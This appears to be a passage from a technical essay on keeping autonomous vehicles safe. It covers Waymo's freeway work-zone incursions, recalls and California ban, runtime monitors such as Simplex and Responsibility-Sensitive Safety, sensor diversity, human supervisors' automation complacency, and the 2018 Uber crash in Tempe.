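Operators can mark some of these limits on the map in advance. Road agencies plan many closures ahead of time, for example, so an operator can add them before the crew arrives. California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, which the state approved on 28 April 2026, extend this to emergencies (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can electronically mark out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). This helps only if somebody sends the request, and even then the cars nearest the emergency may have to recognise it themselves,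 because a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes.

Making the car more sensitive would also cause more false alarms, because cones often stand beside open lanes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 1,000 such stretches for every closed lane, and that its detector catches 99% of closures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the open stretches. It will raise about ten false alarms for each true one. If the car stopped at every alarm, it would make about ten needless stops in fast traffic for each closed lane it avoided. Slowing down is a less disruptive response to a doubtful signal, though a slow car on a freeway is also a hazard.

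A car that recognises its limits must also respond to them correctly. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 over flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that, on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down without stopping. In these cases the car detected the hazard but chose the wrong response. NHTSA recorded that, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. These measures kept the cars away from places and conditions where they would have had to judge the water for themselves.

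### Smaller domains inside the large one

Bloomfield and Rushby want safety to depend as little as possible on learned perception, so they suggest dividing the domain into small pieces called micro-ODDs. One might be a dry freeway in daylight with no roadworks, and another might be the same freeway at night beside a work zone. The perception system has fewer things to tell apart within each piece, and engineers can collect evidence for that piece instead of relying on an average over everything the car does.

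If the evidence for freeways at night is poor, dividing the domain lets the operator withdraw the cars from freeways at night and leave the rest of the service running. The division can also change what the car does when it is unsure. In a single large domain, the car typically carries on until it detects a reason to stop. With micro-ODDs, engineers could require it to keep confirming that it is in the micro-ODD it assumes. Lane markings that match the map and other traffic moving normally in the same lane would be signs of an ordinary freeway. If the lane ahead is strangely empty, the car might have grounds to switch to the more cautious rules for roadworks even if it has detected no cones.

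But this is only a partial answer, since every new piece adds boundaries, and the car has to recognise those as well. Five attributes with four values each already make 1,024 combinations, too many for engineers to study one by one. Nor does the division remove the hardest perceptual question. A car that can't tell whether it is approaching roadworks can't tell which of the two freeway pieces it is in. The benefit depends on whether it is easier to confirm that conditions are ordinary than to detect everything that might be wrong with them, and that will vary from one limit to another. (Engineers can also limit individual manoeuvres, whatever the domain, which is the work of runtime monitors.)

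### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes, and the company had withdrawn them, returned them after repairs and withdrawn them again.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the most detailed account of the spring's events, but it is Waymo's version, because manufacturers write these reports themselves. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned work zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open lane from one under construction. The committee met the next day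 and restricted freeway driving again.

This could be terrifying for a passenger. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo when it drove through a San Francisco work zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo says the system either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but does not say how many incursions each cause explains. The second cause resembles the flood defect, since a car may detect cones and still give them lower priority than another hazard, a problem that better cone detection would not have fixed.

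On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways with nobody aboard. Waymo owns them all, so the recall was a software update and no customer had to bring in a car. The new software recognises work zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works and to allow more remote assistance for cars that still enter a zone.

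Waymo decided much of this alone, as the timetable shows. It first filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, describing the remedy in one general sentence. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, finished updating the fleet on 29 June and filed the detailed description on 2 July. Public rides returned in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The repair soon proved inadequate. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, according to the federal recall report that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers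 drive ahead of the traffic to slow it down. That episode added to the doubts about freeways, though it also raises the question of when a car must obey the police. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV had concluded that the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering work zones where people and machinery were present. The DMV added that this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions that followed incidents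 on 18 May. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review this evidence before deciding whether to lift the restriction.

Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its other freeway markets on the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel and would not say how long the pause would last.

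Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It said its service on surface streets was still providing over half a million trips a week, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo has long defended its safety record by comparing it with human crash rates.

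On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and a separate one over officers directing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. He wrote on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem and that its freeway trips remained suspended.

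### The operator's boundary and the regulator's

"Isolated" is a poor description of these incidents. Waymo's recall reports list 24 incursions in spring and autumn. If the eight from October and early November include the three near Burlingame, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. Such clusters are to be expected in a fleet that shares its software, because a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers enter work zones too, but one driver's mistake is not as strong a sign that the next driver will repeat it.

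The absence of collisions is better evidence for Waymo, but it is limited. Even if each of the eleven autumn incursions had a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of none occurring. And the DMV was concerned about road workers on foot, who could be killed in a single collision.

Waymo's written domain includes every type of road and makes no exception for roadworks, and the DMV's conditions likewise treat construction zones as situations within the domain. The cars were therefore inside their domain the whole time and failed at something they were supposed to handle there. The written domain gave little warning of where they could not cope. Except for the geographic area, the version that Waymo filed in August still had the wording that the DMV approved in March 2025, even though the company had pulled its cars off the freeways twice in between. Anyone who wanted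 to know what Waymo thought safe in May would have needed the operating parameters, which the company can change at any time.

In spring, the operator's control over those parameters allowed a quick response. Waymo began reviewing the Phoenix incursions a day after the cluster of 19 April and restricted freeway driving a day after the cluster of 18 May, while the DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident. An operator sees its own data first and can change the limits for thousands of cars at once. But Waymo also decided when its repair was good enough to return to freeways. US recall law does not require NHTSA to approve a remedy beforehand, and the company had commercial reasons to return. In the autumn, it responded to a run of incursions with a narrower software change, which failed within three days.

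Since the regulator intervened, Waymo must satisfy the California DMV before it can resume driving on freeways in the state. The DMV has no authority elsewhere, so Waymo could end its voluntary pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without the agency's agreement.

The restriction also replaced a limit that the cars had to perceive with one they can check against a map. A driverless Waymo no longer has to detect whether a freeway lane is closed, because it is banned from freeways altogether, and anyone who sees one there knows that something is wrong. The ban is therefore easy to enforce, but it is also crude, because it excludes long stretches without roadworks, where the cars may drive well, and sends trips onto surface streets with more pedestrians and cyclists. Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's reply compares those risks, so it is unclear how much safer the public is overall, although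 freeway workers are clearly better protected.

A narrower ban, such as one covering only freeways with planned works, would have kept more of the service. It would also have depended on complete notices of every closure, or on the cars recognising closures themselves, which they had just failed to do. Two rounds of corrective action in spring and another on 6 November had not stopped the incursions, so the DMV had good reason to choose the cruder limit. Deciding when to lift it will be harder, because the published conditions require evidence of safe detection and response but set no number of closures that the cars must handle correctly and no acceptable error rate.

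## Runtime monitors that limit what the machine may do

California's freeway ban limits where a driverless Waymo may go. Engineers can also limit a car's individual manoeuvres with a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system's actions during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. For example, a monitor might let a learned planner follow, overtake or turn, and intervene only when the planned path leaves too little room to stop. The monitor is usually much simpler than the planner, so engineers may be able to verify it even when they cannot verify the planner.

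### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors, who called it the Simplex architecture. A complex controller drives the car while that is safe. A backup controller, which may only brake the car in its lane, can keep the car safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A decision module monitors the car and chooses which controller is in charge.

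The switching rule has to act before anything goes wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. A car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stationary truck 30 metres away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything. But the state is not recoverable if the backup brakes at 4 m/s², because the car would need 50 metres to stop.

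The module also has to allow for whatever the complex controller might do before the next check. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² in between. By the next check the car would have covered 2 metres and reached 20.2 m/s, and it would need another 51 metres to stop. The module therefore has to hand over when the truck is about 53 metres away.

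This guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. But the decision module, the backup and the data they receive must be correct. A crude backup can recover from fewer states, so it has to take over more often. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup keeps control forever once it has taken over, so every false alarm would end a robotaxi's trip. Later designs, including the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable.

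Engineers disagree about how much they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the decision logic. Another school accepts an unverified backup if the system keeps computing safe trajectories as it runs and can always revert to the latest one. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The drawback is that the vehicle's computer must finish each check in time.

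In aviation this arrangement is called runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended the practice to other aircraft in 2021. A manufacturer that follows it has to show that a monitor will detect when the aircraft is approaching a limit and that a recovery function will then keep the aircraft within that limit. The manufacturer does not also have to show that the complex function is always right.

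Some limits are easy for a runtime monitor to enforce. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the monitor needs no machine learning. A car has no such fixed boundary, because the space it can safely use depends on what the cars around it do.

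### A safe distance from the car in front

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules for that moving boundary called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a busy highway cannot stop others from hitting it. The rules put numbers on the legal duty to take reasonable care, including not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where visibility is limited.

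The rule for following distance is the simplest of these to derive. Two cars drive in the same direction, and the front car brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates until then. It then brakes gently to a stop. The distance is safe if the cars never touch.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
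| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car may accelerate while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | The least the rear car will brake afterwards (gentle braking) | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | The most the front car will brake (hard braking) | 8 m/s² |

While it responds, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

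d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

With the example values, the four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.125 and 25 metres. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a minimum of about 40.4 metres, or roughly two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

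A monitor can apply the formula continuously. As long as the gap exceeds d_min, the monitor does not restrict the planner. When the gap becomes too short, the car has the response time ρ to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since the gap was safe immediately beforehand, the formula guarantees enough room to do this, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for cars moving along a lane. If several cars are nearby, the monitor calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

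The proof depends on numbers that people choose. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², perhaps because it has run into something, the rear car may hit it. Engineers could guard against this by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but the minimum distance would then rise to about 65 metres, and the car would treat all moving traffic as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help settle these values, because they determine what one driver may assume about another. People make this judgement during assurance, and the monitor applies the result many times a second.

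### Correcting an action gradually

A Simplex switch is abrupt because the car goes from full freedom to the backup's braking in a single step. A safety filter instead modifies the planner's action, ideally by no more than safety requires. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), the filter's monitor reduces the situation, and sometimes also the intended action, to a single number called the safety margin.

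A control barrier function is one way to define that margin. Engineers choose a function h of the car's state x that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under that action, and α is a positive constant. Suppose the margin h is the gap to the front car minus the RSS minimum, and α is 0.5 per second. When the margin is 10 metres, it may shrink by up to 5 metres per second. At 2 metres it may shrink by up to 1 metre per second, and at zero it must not shrink at all. The car can therefore approach the boundary but not cross it, as long as it can always brake hard enough to satisfy the inequality.

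The hard part is finding a function that satisfies that last condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) notes that switching rules derived from barrier functions become overcautious if the functions are too restrictive, and that safety filters can chatter, or turn on and off in quick succession. A passenger would feel this as repeated, sharp braking.

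### When the monitor relies on the same perception

The RSS formula uses an estimate of the front car's speed from perception. If perception overstates that speed by 10%, the monitor uses 22 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s. The last term of the formula grows from 25 to 30.25 metres, and the minimum gap falls to about 35.1 metres. The monitor therefore accepts a gap 5.3 metres too short. If the front car brakes hard at that moment and the rear car does no more than the rule requires, the rear car will hit the front car at about 6.5 m/s, or 14.5 mph.

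In this example, the monitor's formula, proof and code are all correct, but they apply to a front car travelling at 22 m/s. Understating the speed is less dangerous, but a 10% error in that direction makes the monitor require about 45.1 metres and brake at safe gaps. If perception misses the front car altogether, the monitor imposes no limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the problem by dividing the world model in two. The local model records what is around the car and where. The domain model describes how things move, including braking, friction and reaction times. People can write and verify the guard's domain model. But if the guard takes its local model from the planner's perception system, neither the guard nor the planner protects a pedestrian who is missing from that model. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS and similar proposals for this.

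A runtime monitor may have to predict where a person is heading as well as detect them. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the system never established where she was heading. A monitor that relied on the same tracking would have had no path to check the car's plan against.

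### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to guard the learned part and trust it as little as possible, an approach they call the dependability perspective. The case for safety then depends on simple components that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the learned part itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination.

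The two authors do not think this can yet support strong claims. For instance, methods that guarantee that small changes to an image will not change the result do not yet scale to a self-driving car's object detector. Even if they did, the detector could still be consistently wrong.

A car cannot rely on dependability alone, however, because a guard without machine learning has a very crude view of the road. It can detect that something is ahead and brake. That does not deal with every hazard, such as a collision from the side at a junction or a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, and it leads to sudden stops for things that pose no danger. A guard with learned perception could recognise trouble earlier and respond more smoothly, but then somebody has to assure the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that driving needs both perspectives. (They also point out that designers can sometimes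 avoid the problem, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle its own track.)

One proposed arrangement has several layers that can help one another. Two different learned perception systems contribute to a single local model, and a conventional guard checks the planner's actions against that model. A separate emergency backup uses no machine learning. For example, the main system might classify an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at close range. A second, safety-focused system would also detect an obstruction, but early enough to change lanes.

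In this scheme, the learned layers only have to make emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate, which is much easier to show than near-perfection. But the strong assurance comes from the backup, and it covers only the hazards that the backup can detect and an emergency manoeuvre can resolve. In a car, the learned layers must handle many hazards that fall outside that set.

### Diverse sensors and failures that coincide

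Using several kinds of sensor can reduce shared errors. Cameras work poorly in darkness and glare, while lidar supplies its own light and radar measures speed directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely heavily on this approach to reduce the data needed for validation. They want no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about a billion hours of data to demonstrate directly. They argue that if at least two independent subsystems can detect any object, developers could validate the sensing with about 100,000 hours.

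The saving comes from multiplying the two systems' failure rates. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. But if the second system also misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first misses, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often.

Bloomfield and Rushby see good reason to expect such overlap, because some scenes are hard to interpret. They doubt that any test set included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi. Two perception systems with different sensors can still share a gap like that in their training. There is also no feasible way to prove that failures are independent enough for the multiplication, since this would take as much testing as proving the final failure rate directly. Engineers can establish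 modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether diversity and defence in depth were practicable for systems based on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby's later report is more optimistic but still treats diversity as only one part of the protection.

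Using a different kind of algorithm also provides diversity. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the design by Bansal and colleagues, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses conventional geometry to group lidar points. Engineers can prove that it will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the detector would be certain to find a half-metre-high obstacle within 30 metres. The car would have to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

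This detector cannot tell what an obstacle is or which lane it is in, so the car may brake for something harmless. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the monitor also use the learned system's lane detection, which safety standards would normally forbid. They show that, under their assumptions, this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The monitor may not use any output that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor. The independence assumption is the weak point, because in their test both outputs come from one end-to-end model and the same sensor data, so something like glare might well affect both.

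### What monitors do to learned drivers

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mainly of benchmark results, not safety certificates. It predicts that practical systems will need some form of runtime monitoring. The tests of monitors discussed here also used simulators or recorded driving, but they give a good idea of the drawbacks of monitoring.

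Bansal and colleagues replayed a learned driver's commands from an empty road in a scene with a parked obstacle, as if the driver had failed to see it. With the obstacle in its lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all ten runs, while both monitored versions stopped every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no version crashed, but the unmonitored car finished all ten runs, the car with Perception Simplex finished one, and the version that also used lane detection finished seven. In a separate test, the monitor told the planner where the obstacle was instead of braking immediately, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. These results assume stationary obstacles and working sensors, so they are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a child running into the road.

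*AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors, all with the same learned planner, on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of unusual situations. A monitor that braked for violations of the RSS distance reduced the share of routes completed successfully from 63.8% to 55.6%, and one that slowed the car whenever the planner's own scores suggested uncertainty reduced it to 46.3%. A car that brakes and then has no way around the problem often stays where it is.

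Besides braking, the paper's own system checks each planned trajectory against written rules, corrects the perceived scene with extra detectors and a vision-language model, and looks for another manoeuvre if it rejects the plan. The results below, from a somewhat larger set of routes, show what each step contributed.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
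| Learned planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The full system, given perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule-based checks prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful trips. Better perception improved both figures, because the checks missed fewer pedestrians and responded to fewer objects that were not there. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled the collisions, since driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how severe the collisions are, which a count per route does not show. The vision-language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is acceptable for a stopped car but far too slow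 for an imminent crash.

Some monitors look inside the planner instead of checking its output. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a model's planned path matches its own written description of the manoeuvre. This can expose a contradiction between the two, but a model that has missed a cyclist may describe and plan the same dangerous turn.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict collisions from a planner's internal data and its forecasts of how other road users would move. When the car braked at each alarm, its collision rate in simulated dangerous scenarios fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. The monitor depended partly on the planner's perception. Across the four planners tested on recorded driving, 10.6% to 20.7% of the predicted collisions involved an object that the planner had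 not detected. A version of the monitor that used only the internal data still identified some of these, though fewer than when the planner had detected the object.

False alarms look much worse on ordinary roads because danger there is rare, as closed lanes are. About half of the moments in the simulated scenarios were dangerous, compared with only about 8% in the recorded driving, even though the researchers counted any plan that came within a metre of another road user as dangerous. Xiong and colleagues found that a monitor allowed one false alarm every two minutes detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. It had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds to detect 71% to 84%. Passengers would not put up with a car that braked that often for no reason, and it would put the drivers behind at risk. The researchers could not measure performance at a more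 realistic rate, such as one false alarm an hour, because their test recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving.

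## The person on board as supervisor

When a runtime monitor misses a dangerous action, the person in the driver's seat may be the last protection. Owners of cars with Level 2 automation have this job whenever they use it, and companies employ people to do the same job in test cars. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls this arrangement human-on-the-loop, because the machine acts while a person watches and can take control. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must make the decisions at key points.

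A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act in the time left. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph is not going to brake for a stopped truck 400 feet ahead. A hard stop takes about 90 feet, which leaves almost five seconds before it is too late to brake, but the driver may not be able to use all of that time because a car that will brake and a car that won't behave identically at first. If the software normally begins a gentle stop about 220 feet from an obstacle, a supervisor who waits to see whether it does so has only two seconds left. A supervisor could brake early every time, but would then in effect be driving the car.

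### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why this job is so hard. It discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails.

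Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. Yet operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

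The operator also needs to know what has been happening. In plants under manual control, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone has had no such preparation, and may not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

Supervisors also have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking only for a hand on a car's steering wheel has much the same weakness, since a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention.

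Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to judge the machine. If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, a person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only ask whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training, whereas a person who buys a Level 2 car needs only an ordinary driving licence.

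Bainbridge's argument does not transfer perfectly to cars, because most owners still drive some of the time and know what good driving looks like. But drivers usually have much less time to respond than plant operators. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process themselves if it could safely run on for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response essential, whatever it cost. She thought nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

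### A better machine with a worse supervisor

A supervisor's loss of attention could raise the rate of uncaught errors, which is the machine's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses.

| The machine errs dangerously | The supervisor catches | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 99% | One per million miles |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 80% | One per 500,000 miles |
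| Once in a million miles | 50% | One per two million miles |
| Once in a million miles | 99% | One per 100 million miles |

Between the first row and the third, the machine improves a hundredfold, but the car as a whole becomes only twice as safe. In the second row, the car is less safe than in the first, even though the machine is ten times better. A company could therefore improve its software for years and make its supervised cars more dangerous along the way.

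A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would see the first machine make a dangerous error about every ten months, often enough to keep the driver wary. The machine in the third row would make one about every 83 years, so almost all of the driver's experience would suggest that watching was pointless.

The catch rates of 80% and 50% are guesses, but evidence supports the direction of the effect. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Psychologists call the resulting poor monitoring "automation complacency". They have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial work.

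### What takeover experiments measure

In a typical takeover experiment, a participant sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or doing another task. The car then signals the participant to take over before it reaches an obstacle. The time budget is the set number of seconds between the signal and the moment the car would reach the obstacle. The takeover time runs from the signal until the participant takes control, usually by steering or braking.

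*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. On average, people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

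Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and the spread around it were highly correlated, which matters because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In an invented example, drivers watching the road take two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, while drivers using a phone take four seconds, with a standard deviation of two. If the times follow a bell curve and the car gives seven seconds' warning, practically all of the watchful drivers will respond in time, but about 7% of the phone users will not, even though their average is three seconds shorter than the warning.

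A fast takeover may also be a bad one. Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it covered how long people took to take over, not how well they then drove. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025), a later review that considers both, notes that drivers with a longer time budget generally took over more slowly but performed better. People given more time probably use some of it to look around. If a company advertises short takeover times, its drivers might therefore be taking the wheel before they understand the situation.

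Drivers probably take over better in these experiments than they would in ordinary driving. They know that researchers are testing them, and a second takeover may come minutes after the first, whereas on the road it could come years later. More importantly, the car in the experiments usually alerts the driver to take over, but a Level 2 car cannot warn its driver about a truck it has not detected.

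Evidence from ordinary driving is less encouraging. Pfister cites a study by Morando and colleagues of people driving their own cars. As soon as drivers switched on the automation, they paid less attention to the road and controlled the steering wheel less. Because the decline began at once, it looks more like a decision, perhaps an unconscious one, that the car can manage than like the fatigue that Bainbridge described.

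### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a lit street in Tempe at night. The car was driving itself, with one operator at the wheel.

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them.

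The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design prevented it from braking hard for the next second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. When the second ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

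Removing the delay alone would not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within this limit for the whole 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated its braking on 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

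Uber therefore relied on the operator in exactly the situations where its software held back. She had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She turned the wheel two hundredths of a second before the car hit the woman and braked afterwards.

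The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and start responding. This estimate may be too strict. With full braking, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Full braking that began just over a second before impact might therefore have been enough to avoid the collision, which would have given an attentive operator nearly a second more than the NTSB allowed.

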